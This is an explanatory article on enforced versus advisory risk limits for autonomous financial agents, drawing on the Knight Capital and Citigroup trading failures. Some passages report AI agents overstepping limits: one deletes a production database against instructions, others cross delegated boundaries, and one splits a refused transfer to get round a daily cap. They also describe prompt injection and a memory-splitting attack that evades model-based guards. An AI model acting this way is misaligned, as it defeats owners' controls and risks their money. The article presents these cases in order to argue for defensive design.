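# Enforced Risk Limits and Advisory Risk Monitoring for Autonomous Financial Agents

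## Risk rules for software that moves money

An autonomous financial agent is a program that chooses and carries out transactions for a person or firm without a human confirming each one. These agents trade shares and cryptocurrencies, pay for data and computing, lend, borrow and rebalance portfolios. Many now run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, which makes them flexible but hard to predict. The owner of the money usually sets risk rules for the agent, such as a ceiling on daily spending or a list of approved recipients.

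Those rules can be applied in two ways. A *policy engine* checks each proposed transaction against written rules and permits or refuses it before it takes effect. An *advisory control* is a dashboard, alert, warning or instruction that reports or recommends but does not block the transaction. The same rule can lead to very different losses depending on which of the two applies it. Enforcement is often the obvious choice for a simple spending cap, but it can block a transaction that the owner badly needed, and some goals cannot be achieved by a mechanism that can only refuse transactions.

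### The agent loop and its control points

Authority over money makes a program a financial agent, however simple its reasoning. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) uses the power to create or discharge an obligation as the test. A simple script that can spend from a wallet may therefore qualify, while a portfolio assistant that only explains a risk report does not.

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, details the loop in which the agent works. The agent reads market and account data, along with a record of its earlier results, and chooses a candidate action. An execution module then turns that action into an order with a direction, size, price limit and expiry. The outcome goes back into the agent's memory, as does any rejection by a risk check, so the agent can use the rejection in its next attempt.

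A proposal takes effect through either a tool call or a cryptographic signature. A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and ordinary software executes, for instance by passing an order to a broker. A signature authorises a transfer on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) compares such a transfer with a request to a weather service. A wrong weather query does little harm, while a final transfer to the wrong address is a permanent loss. The signing key is also a bearer asset, so whoever holds it controls the money.

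A control can sit at any of five points on this path:

- In the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. A *prompt instruction* is a risk rule in that text, which the model may or may not follow.
- At the tool call, where ordinary software receives the model's request and can drop it.
- At signing, if a separate service holds the key and can decline to use it.
- At settlement, when the money changes hands. A bank can reject an instruction here. So can a *smart account*, a blockchain account under the control of program code, which can refuse a transaction even when its signature is correct.
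- After the event, in logs, alerts and reconciliations. These come too late for the transaction they describe, though they may help someone stop the next one.

A check loses much of its value if the transaction can change between the check and the payment. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, demonstrate this with a prototype, running 36 simulated attacks against each of three arrangements. With no independent check, all 36 succeeded. When the software coordinating the agent did the checking, 20 succeeded. It caught excessive amounts, wrong assets, expired mandates and missing approvals, but an attacker could still change the recipient after the check or reuse an old approval. No attacks succeeded when the component making the payment required a single-use authorisation tied to the exact amount, asset and recipient. All three arrangements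 allowed the eight legitimate transactions. The prototype called no live language model, and the design of the third arrangement almost guaranteed that the attacks would fail. The experiment therefore shows where the weakness is, but doesn't measure how often it would affect real agents.

### Advice to a person and advice to a model

The word "guardrail" is ambiguous. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, gives it as another name for a rule that can block an action a model proposes, such as a refund above an authority limit. Gong, Samawi and Medda use "AI guardrail" for an instruction about the model's behaviour, which the model can fail to follow. A buyer who is told only that an agent "has guardrails" therefore learns very little about whether a forbidden payment can go through.

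Advice to a person works only if somebody is watching, understands the warning and has the authority and time to act. Trading firms therefore add controls that interrupt the order itself. A *soft block* shows a warning and stops an order until the person placing it chooses to continue. A *hard block* refuses an order, and the person or agent placing it cannot override the refusal. An *approval step* holds a transaction until an authorised person accepts it. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gives guidance to investment firms and national supervisors in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks as well.

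A soft block is meant to make a person pause and reflect before continuing with an order. When an agent places the order, the warning is only added to the model's input, and the model's output determines whether the order proceeds. An approval step remains effective, provided that the agent cannot also act as the approver.

Instructions to the model are easy to write and can cover rules that would be hard to program, but they work only if the model obeys them. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this practice "Pretty Please" enforcement and cites a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. An instruction can fail through ordinary error or because an attacker has planted contrary text in a web page or document that the agent reads. It can also be lost when a system condenses a long conversation to save space and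 drops side constraints, a problem that *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) deals with. A second model acting as a guard can fail too. Baracaldo describes an attack that got past three model-based guards by hiding a forbidden instruction in pieces in an agent's memory.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured how much obedience matters. They gave agents a procurement project with steps to carry out once, in a certain order, and with some steps cancelled midway. The rules and the model stayed fixed while the coupling between the record and the model varied. For a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, working without step-by-step reasoning at each turn, the share of projects completed without error rose as follows:

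| How the task record reached the agent | Share completed without error |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 0.38 |
| An exact checklist, refreshed every turn | 0.55 |
| A direct instruction at each turn | 0.84 |
| The same instruction plus a gate that refused violations | 0.98 |

In one episode, the checklist correctly showed a step as done, and the model acknowledged this but repeated the step anyway.

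The gap between instruction and enforcement shrinks as models improve. When the same model reasoned at each turn, the two no longer differed significantly. Enforcement also did harm on one benchmark, where the agent had to recognise a cue in free text. A gate built on a faulty reading of the cue pushed a smaller model below the score it got with no help. These were office tasks, not trades, but the same lesson applies to trading. An owner who adds a gate relies on the gate being right instead of on the model obeying, which is worthwhile when the rule is precise. *Permitted but Unauthorized (2026)*, a study of agents that overstep the task delegated to them, concludes that enforcement has to happen in a layer below the model. Several of the models it tested crossed the boundary when they had the means, and those that held back did so to avoid harm, not because the act was outside their remit.

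### A rule as a yes-or-no function

A policy engine needs rules in a form that a program can evaluate. Let *s* stand for the current state (balances, the day's spending so far, prices) and *a* for the proposed action (amount, asset, recipient). A rule is then a function:

R(s, a) = permit or refuse

A daily limit of $5,000 permits an action if the day's spending plus the new amount is $5,000 or less. An *allowlist* contains the only recipients, assets or contracts an agent may deal with, and a rule based on it permits an action if the recipient is on the list. An engine with both rules might permit a transfer only if it satisfies both.

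*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents (2026)* describes a monitor that suspends an agent's tool call, works out the state the call would produce, and checks that state against the rule. If the state is forbidden, the monitor discards it and sends the agent an explanation. This suits payments, whose effect is known in advance, but is harder to apply to trades, because the final price and the amount filled may be unknown until the order executes.

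A limit's effect depends on what the function counts. Trading limits often apply to *notional value*, the full value of an order or position, including borrowed money and before subtracting any offsetting positions. An agent that puts up $2,000 of its own money and borrows $8,000 to buy a cryptocurrency holds a position with a notional value of $10,000. That purchase would pass a $5,000 limit on the agent's own cash but exceed a $5,000 notional limit. The function also needs accurate inputs. A program on a blockchain cannot look up prices itself, so it relies on an *oracle*, a service that supplies outside data. If the oracle's price is wrong, the engine will still enforce the limit based on that price.

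The way rules combine also matters. *AESP (2026)*, a proposed payment protocol for agents, runs eight checks for each policy and approves an action if any one policy passes. If an owner adds an emergency policy with a $50,000 ceiling, the everyday $5,000 ceiling no longer limits any payment that the emergency policy covers, and the owner may not notice. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems (2026)* uses the opposite rule, in which one refusal overrides any number of permissions. This rule fails more safely but blocks more legitimate business.

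### What an enforcing mechanism needs

The standard account of such a mechanism is Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel had to assume that some of those users were hostile. The panel proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The panel set three requirements for the monitor, all of which also apply to an agent with a wallet.

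The mechanism must check every transaction. A spending limit on one account gives little protection if the agent also holds a key to another account or can reach the bank through a route that skips the check.

An enforced risk limit must be tamper-proof. If an agent can edit the file containing its own limit, that limit is advisory, regardless of how the vendor describes it.

The check must be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that the first two conditions hold. This favours a few plain comparisons of amounts and addresses over a language model acting as judge. Plain comparisons also take less time and computation. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, hard enforcement added no model calls and no delay, while a judging model needed 10 to 30 calls per episode, at a median of 0.82 seconds each.

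Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell machine. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs relied on the operating system for essential services, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. The check was therefore not always invoked. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to verify.

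Recent designs for AI agents also separate proposing an action from approving it. In *From Intent to Execution Grant (2026)*, a model may propose an action, or even a change to the policy, but never makes the final decision to release it. The reference monitor enforces rules but does not determine what they should be. Even a flawless monitor will enforce a badly chosen limit, and it will not stop harm caused by an action the rules permit.

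### What refusal can and cannot guarantee

There is also a mathematical limit on what a mechanism can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program when a violation is about to happen. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that such a mechanism can enforce only rules of the form "nothing bad happens", which computer scientists call safety properties. Basin and co-authors (2012) later explained that these rules require that nothing bad happen at any point, and that the sequence of actions so far is enough to tell whether the program has complied.

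The mechanism has information only about past steps and the step being attempted, so it can enforce a rule only if a violation would occur at a definite step. A rule that something good must eventually happen has no such step. The good thing could still happen later, however long it has been delayed, so refusing a step is never justified. In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service. Once the seller has taken the money, a monitor can block any action other than delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can just stop.

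The rule "never exceed $5,000 a day" fits the enforceable form exactly. The engine refuses the payment that would take the day's total over the limit, and an agent that does nothing complies with the rule.

Refusing transactions cannot enforce the rule "repay the loan before it is liquidated". Suppose an agent has borrowed $6,000 against $10,000 of cryptocurrency. If the value of that collateral falls too far, the lender liquidates it, meaning the lender sells it to recover the debt. Liquidation is a definite moment at which the rule is broken, but refusing transactions can neither make the agent repay before then nor stop prices from falling. Schneider considers a similar rule, that nobody should wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, and finds it unenforceable because no mechanism can stop time from passing. Basin and co-authors build this limit into the theory by separating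 actions that a mechanism can prevent from those that it can only observe.

The two rules can also conflict. The $5,000 daily limit blocks full repayment of the $6,000 debt when repayment is most urgent. An owner can exempt repayments from the limit or replace the goal with a related rule that can be enforced, such as a ban on new borrowing above 40 per cent of the collateral's value. That makes liquidation less likely without ruling it out. A mechanism that can add its own transactions, rather than only block others, could repay automatically, but it would still need available cash and time for the payment to settle. Someone has to notice and act on the remaining risks, so a good alert is useful in its own right.

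### One transfer under two designs

An agent might hold $100,000 and be allowed to pay only addresses on its allowlist. It reads an invoice, possibly forged, and proposes to send $20,000 to an unlisted address. In the advisory design, the agent holds the signing key and a monitor watches the account. In the enforced design, a policy engine must approve every transfer before it can settle.

| Moment | Advisory design | Enforced design |
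|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent prepares the transfer; nobody else has to know | The policy engine receives the amount and the address |
| Before settlement | The agent signs and sends | The engine refuses, and the agent receives the reason |
| Settlement | $20,000 goes to the unlisted address | No money moves |
| Afterwards | The owner gets an alert about a completed payment | The owner finds a refused attempt in the log |
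| Left in the account | $80,000 | $100,000 |

In the advisory design, even a fast and accurate alert reaches the owner too late to save the $20,000, and the agent keeps its key to the other $80,000 until the owner revokes it. An alert before signing would help only if something made the agent wait for a reply. An instruction in the prompt might have worked, since the model could have read the rule and dropped the payment, but the owner might never learn that the agent had nearly made it.

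There are also limits to what the owner can reconstruct afterwards. Gong, Samawi and Medda examined 1,193 small payments on Base, a public blockchain. Anyone could read the payer, the recipient, the amount and the period for which the authorisation was valid. The ledger did not record the payer's mandate, any policy decision, or whether the seller delivered. A monitor that reads only the ledger can therefore report that $20,000 left the account, but it would need other records to establish whether the owner had agreed to the payment.

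After a refusal, the agent has the reason the transfer failed and can try another way to send the money. If the only rule were the $5,000 daily limit, it could send the whole $20,000 in four payments over four days, and the owner's only protection would be the chance to notice after the first. The allowlist blocks those payments, but not a harmful payment to an address already on the list. If the invoice is genuine and comes from a new supplier, the hard block also delays a payment that the owner wanted. An approval step handles this case better. *AESP* sends any action that no policy permits to a review, so the $20,000 would stay in the account while a person checked the address. The review takes that person's time, and a tired reviewer might approve a forged invoice.

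### Enforcement without minimal trust

How well a limit protects the customer also depends on who runs the policy engine. Suppose a company runs it on its own server and also holds the signing key. The agent cannot bypass the check, so the $20,000 transfer fails every time. But the customer still depends on the company, because an employee might raise the limit, an intruder might take over an administrator's account, or a faulty update might switch the check off. The *trusted set* is the people, companies, programs and data sources that must behave correctly for a limit to hold. Here it includes the company, its staff and its software.

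A system is *trust-minimised* when as few people, companies and programs as possible can let a forbidden transaction through or change the rule. A smart account can move towards this by putting the check into code on the blockchain instead of relying on the company's server to make the final decision. This changes who and what must be trusted, but the list may not be short. It can include the programmers who wrote the code, anyone with a key that can replace it, and the oracle if a rule depends on prices.

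A risk monitor can also require very little trust without stopping any transactions. For example, anyone can run an open-source monitor against a public blockchain and check its alerts against the ledger.

Much of the difference between a large trusted set and a small one is in who can change the rule. Gong, Samawi and Medda treat this power as a separate layer of control, which covers who holds the signing and upgrade keys and how a policy is changed. A system might require several keyholders to agree to a higher limit, or impose a delay before it takes effect. *AESP* requires a human to authorise any change that widens an agent's permissions, with checks as strong as biometric verification. These measures can prove that the right keys approved a change, but not that the change was wise. If an owner unwisely raises the $5,000 limit, the system will enforce the new limit as strictly as the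 old one.

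## Knight Capital, 2012: a position monitor that could not stop trading

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital Americas, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on unintended trades. Senior staff could see the positions building up from the moment the market opened, but Knight had not connected its limits to anything that could stop the orders. The faulty software contained no AI, but like an AI trading agent, it placed orders without a person confirming each one and worked far faster than the people watching it.

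The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. Its settlement with Knight, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), reconstructs the day in detail. Knight accepted the settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

### One server out of eight

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Some of that trading went through an automated router called SMARS, which received a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other venues to fill it.

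An old function in the router, Power Peg, relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled.

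In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated the old function. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

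On 1 August seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag activated Power Peg. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in addition to the $460 million loss.

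### The warnings and limits Knight already had

The earliest warning came before the faulty trading started. From about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of Knight staff that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that making them part of Knight's monitoring could have prevented the day's events. An advisory alert might have been enough at that stage if someone had recognised Power Peg as a function the firm had abandoned nine years earlier.

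Once the market opened, Knight's main risk tool was PMON, a monitor that showed positions after trades had executed. Senior staff saw a large volume of positions accumulating in the "33 Account", which temporarily held several kinds of position, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. PMON did not display account limits, so viewers had to know them already, and it generated no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

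The account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, which counts purchases and short sales together instead of offsetting them. Knight had not linked this limit to any automated control on its overall exposure, so the router kept sending orders. In the terms used for software agents, the limit was an advisory control, and a weak one because the screen did not show it.

Knight also had controls that could refuse orders, but they did not stop the faulty ones. The systems that received customers' orders checked them for errors before passing them to the router, but the 212 parent orders were genuine, and the router created the faulty child orders after those checks. A separate control capped how far an order's price could stray from the best quote, at 9.5 per cent, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as the parent orders had. Knight had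 no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It did know how to build an automatic stop, since one trading group had one for certain strategies that exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

Knight therefore had no mechanism at the last step before the market that checked every transaction, which is Anderson's first requirement for an enforcing mechanism. Power Peg's old counter had also enforced a limit, but it was part of the software it restrained, and a change to that software disabled it without anyone noticing.

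Knight had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Power Peg was still on those servers, so new customer orders began to activate it there too.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, less than two years earlier. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or on an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches buyers and sellers. One of its targets was "naked" access, in which a broker let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identifier without any prior check. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty algorithm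 that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to detect the problem, the exposure is:

1,000 orders × 120 seconds × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million

The rule requires automated controls, reasonably designed to stop the following orders before they reach the market:

- orders that would exceed a preset credit threshold for a customer or a capital threshold for the broker
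- orders with an implausible price or size, or that appear to be duplicates
- orders that fail a legal condition that applies before entry, such as a trading halt
- orders for securities that the broker or customer may not trade

The thresholds have to count orders entered, not just trades completed. The SEC rejected a commenter's proposal to block new orders only after executed trades had passed a limit, because exposure builds up too quickly in electronic markets. It did let brokers discount orders that are unlikely to execute according to a sound model. It also suggested "early warning" alerts as a customer approaches a threshold, in addition to the block.

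The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks. It is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier, yet some brokers had relied on customers' assurances that their controls were suitable. A customer who wants faster trading has a reason to loosen a check, while the broker may have to cover the resulting losses. The rule lets a broker assign specific checks to a customer only if the customer is a registered broker-dealer and is better placed to perform them. Exchanges can add their own checks.

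The broker's surveillance staff must receive execution reports immediately, but they can analyse them for fraud and manipulation later. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the loss. In the reviews behind that certificate, Knight had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

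The case against Knight was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). Compliance is still uneven, partly because brokers choose their own thresholds. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* summarises recent findings by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, including that some firms set unreasonable credit and capital thresholds.

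### AI agents that trade through a broker

The Market Access Rule applies to brokers with access to the market, so a share order from a customer's AI agent must pass the same checks as one from a person before a broker sends it to an exchange. The agent's developer cannot take over those checks unless it is a registered broker-dealer. Telling the agent in its prompt to trade carefully does not satisfy the rule.

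The rule protects the customer less than the broker because its financial thresholds exist to limit the broker's exposure. An agent with $10,000 of a customer's cash could lose all of it in orders of normal size and price without breaching a threshold, so a customer who wants to stop at a $1,000 loss needs another control. The rule also covers only securities on exchanges and alternative trading systems, so it does not apply to an agent's payments or its trades in other assets.

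Regulators have so far issued advice about AI agents but no new pre-trade requirements. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) had a new section on generative AI. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA suggested that autonomous agents may need novel oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (January 2026), FINRA executive Greg Ruppert listed trade execution among the uses that brokers were beginning to explore and warned that agents may exceed their intended authority. The post created no new requirements, but Ruppert reminded firms that existing rules apply whatever the technology.

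FINRA went further in its next annual report, in December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes the report's suggested practices, which include keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems and giving someone clear authority to shut them down. Removing access is a strong form of enforcement, but it does not help a firm whose agent exists to trade, and firms remain free to ignore the suggestion.

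At the SEC, chairman Paul Atkins, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, said in May 2026 that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy, and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. That principle is clear when a broker runs its own agent. It is harder to apply when the customer connects an agent from another company, which the brokerage Robinhood began to allow shortly afterwards, according to Miczulski, in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*

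In June, seven members of Congress, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), wrote to Atkins about such arrangements. They noted disclosures in which brokerage platforms disclaimed any control, supervision or monitoring of the agents. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions or order size, and whether using an outside agent changes the broker's duties. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply by 13 August, two weeks after the deadline. The examination priorities that the SEC (2026) announced in October included brokers' trading practices, supervision and emerging technologies, but did not mention AI agents.

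### Whether a better dashboard would have sufficed

Knight's unwanted positions, counting both purchases and short sales, reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate the 33 Account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second, too fast for a person watching even the best monitor to prevent it.

A better dashboard might still have prevented most of the loss. The estimates below assume that positions grew at a steady rate and that losses were proportional to position size.

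| Time until the router was disconnected | Unwanted positions | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 15 minutes | $2.2 billion | $153 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The early figures are probably too high, because the failed repair made the problem worse as the morning went on. An alarm at the open and a disconnection within five minutes could have prevented roughly nine-tenths of the loss.

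A dashboard alone probably would not have produced that response. Senior staff noticed the abnormal positions at the open, but the router kept trading for 45 minutes while the technology team searched for the cause. Staff could have disconnected it without knowing the cause, but they needed an instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards. The SEC faulted Knight for not having clear guidance of this kind. Staff also had a reason to hesitate, because the router carried about 1 per cent of all trading in listed US shares and disconnecting it on a false alarm would have been expensive. People can also dismiss a clear warning, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022.

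An automatic block would have removed the hesitation, but its effect would have depended on the rule it enforced. If Knight had enforced a firm-wide limit of $500 million on unwanted positions, the router would have reached it in about three and a half minutes, on the same assumptions, at a cost of about $35 million. Enforcing the $2 million limit on the 33 Account would have cut the loss much further, but it might have interrupted legitimate trading on busy days, because the account also held positions from ordinary business.

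Knight could have used a more precise rule that refused any child order that would take the total beyond the size of the parent order. This rule requires no judgement about how much risk the firm can bear, and it would have caught the error on each of the 212 parent orders as soon as the router tried to overfill it. The check would have to run outside the router's code, so that a change like the one in 2005 could not disable it. It would also have to count orders still waiting in the market, because Knight was receiving nearly 1,500 executions a second and a tally of completed trades would have lagged behind. Staff would still have needed an alert that one server was running the wrong code.

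## Citigroup, 2022: hard blocks, soft blocks and alerts on one order

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London-based securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. Unlike Knight, which had no automatic limit on its total position, Citigroup had hard blocks, soft blocks, automatic suspensions and two monitoring teams, and all of them applied to this order. These controls kept most of the order from the market, but the firm still sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader intended.

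Two UK regulators fined the firm, Citigroup Global Markets Limited, in May 2024: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order from one control to the next. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also covers four years of earlier problems with the firm's controls.

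### A number in the wrong field

The trader's desk sold clients products that track share prices and traded the underlying shares to offset its risk. That morning, a UK public holiday, the firm received a request to sell futures on a world share index. The trader set out to hedge part of the European exposure by selling a basket of 349 stocks. A tool that could have worked out the basket's contents was down, so the trader entered the order directly in PTE, the desk's order management system.

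PTE accepted the size of a basket either as a money value or as a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, which made the basket worth $444 billion.

A missing price then hid the mistake. The trader checked the size in only one field, which normally showed the number of units multiplied by the previous day's closing price. The price feed was unavailable, so PTE used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

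### What each control stopped

PTE passed orders to CitiSmart, the firm's electronic trading system, where the trader had chosen an algorithm that sold each stock in small pieces over the rest of the day, in line with that stock's usual trading volume.

| Control, in order | Effect on the basket | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in PTE | Cancelled 58 of the 349 stock orders | $248 billion |
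| Soft blocks in PTE | The trader overrode them all | None |
| Final confirmation window | The trader clicked "OK" | None |
| Entry checks in CitiSmart | Refused 7 orders | $7 billion |
| Alerts about 284 large orders | Staff did not escalate them | None |
| Automatic suspensions in CitiSmart | Paused 242 orders that had begun to sell | $163 billion |

The remaining 42 orders, worth $24.6 billion by the FCA's count, could continue until the trader cancelled everything. CitiSmart had rejected the seven orders because of missing data and closed markets, not because of their size.

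Published figures differ because they refer to different points on this path. The PRA uses the $196 billion that PTE sent to CitiSmart, while the FCA's press release uses the $189 billion that CitiSmart accepted. The release also gives $255 billion as the amount blocked, which combines the $248 billion that PTE cancelled with the $7 billion that CitiSmart refused. The FCA's "two hard blocks" are two kinds of limit, one on an order's value and one on its number of shares. The PRA counts 65 hard-block messages for the 58 cancelled orders, so seven orders may have breached both limits, although neither regulator confirms this.

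The amounts in the table overstate how much selling the controls prevented. CitiSmart was spreading the sales over a whole day, so only a small part of any order would have reached the market before the trader noticed. If the 58 blocked orders had been executed at the same pace as the rest, total sales might have been about $3.2 billion instead of $1.4 billion. On that rough estimate, the hard blocks more than halved the unwanted sales. The slow schedule was part of how the trade was executed rather than a risk control, but it gave the trader time to find the error. An agent that sends its whole order at once would not allow that time.

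### 711 warnings in one window

At 08:56, PTE displayed a pop-up with 711 warning messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Hard and soft blocks appeared in the same list. PTE let the trader choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings" without first scrolling through the list. The trader chose to override, which cancelled the 58 orders with hard blocks and let the other 291 proceed.

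Most of the messages warned that an order for a single stock was worth more than $50 million or exceeded 30 per cent of that stock's average daily trading volume. The warnings were correct, but hundreds of lines about individual stocks obscured the simpler fact that the whole basket was thousands of times too large.

PTE did have a soft block for that error, set at $100 million for a basket's total value. The basket triggered it, but PTE could not display the total because of the missing price. The message read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" was the firm's term for a basket's total value). According to the PRA, the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see even that message. It is safer for a control to refuse an order when it cannot calculate the amount it is supposed to check.

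Better presentation might not have been enough. After the override, the trader clicked "OK" on a second warning, which was short and clear. It showed 291 orders with a total value of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended value.

Habit may partly explain this. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a PTE pop-up about price limits and confirmed the order. The warning was genuine, and the firm suffered a minor loss. The trader said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, internal auditors had found that managers in a related share-trading business did not check whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in PTE were appropriate. Without such checks, managers cannot tell useful warnings from those that traders dismiss automatically.

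ESMA's 2026 briefing, which followed up on the crash, recommends that traders have to take an active step to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. It also recommends that several soft blocks at once alert the staff who monitor trading. Retyping the order might have led this trader to notice the wrong field. It would help less with an AI agent, which could instantly resubmit the same wrong number. A more reliable check would use software that the agent cannot change to compare the order with the amount in the owner's original instruction.

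### Alerts while the shares were selling

The team that normally watched orders from the firm's own desks was on planned leave. At 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up, it had handed its work to the Electronic Execution desk, which usually monitored orders from outside clients. The team was already short of staff, with one post unfilled for a year.

Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, CitiSmart generated 284 alerts, one for each order it had accepted, because each order was worth more than $25 million. The covering desk's monitoring screen showed that all the alerts came from a single desk and trader, but its staff did not escalate them. As share prices fell, they answered clients' questions, phoned the firm's other trading desks and searched newswires for the cause.

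A separate team watched for signs of disorderly markets. Its system filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it should have received, including those covering most of the value at stake. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The automatic suspensions worked better with the same inattentive staff. CitiSmart paused an order when, for example, orders were going out too fast or the price had moved too far, and the order stayed paused until someone released it, much like an approval step. When nobody responded, the 242 suspended orders stopped selling, while the 42 that had only produced alerts continued. The suspensions came too late to prevent all sales, and 283 of the 284 orders sold some shares.

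The trader discovered the error at 09:07, while checking in a risk system that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The trader expected to see a $1.075 billion position that would gain from rising prices, but the system showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, mostly in European stocks and growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it.

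The risk system was also an advisory control. It worked because the trader looking at it knew what the position should be and had the power to cancel the order, which he or she did about three and a half minutes after noticing the problem. If the covering desk had reacted to the first alerts and had the order cancelled as quickly, the firm would have sold roughly $350 million, a quarter of the actual amount, assuming a steady pace of sales. The alerts were early and accurate enough to prevent most of the damage, but the firm had not put anyone in a position to act on them.

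Meanwhile, an index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes. The falls were steeper in the Nordic countries, at about 6.5 per cent in Denmark, 7 per cent in Finland and 8 per cent in Sweden, according to Nasdaq Stockholm (2024), which runs the Swedish exchange. Prices were close to their earlier levels again after about seven minutes. The UK regulators say only that the falls coincided with the sales, but the exchange found that a Citigroup company was the major seller. The exchange saw no need to reverse the trades (Fortune, 2022), and Citigroup lost $48 million.

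### Gaps in the hard blocks

The hard blocks all worked as the firm had set them, but none of them applied to the total value of a basket. The firm's equivalent desk in New York had used such a limit since May 2013, and in 2022 it was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled the whole basket before any of it reached CitiSmart.

PTE also had a hard block on orders for more than 95 per cent of a stock's average daily volume. It applied to orders going directly to an exchange or outside broker, but not to orders going through CitiSmart's algorithms. According to the FCA, the block would have cancelled every order in the basket if it had applied to them. This kind of gap violates Anderson's requirement that a mechanism check every transaction.

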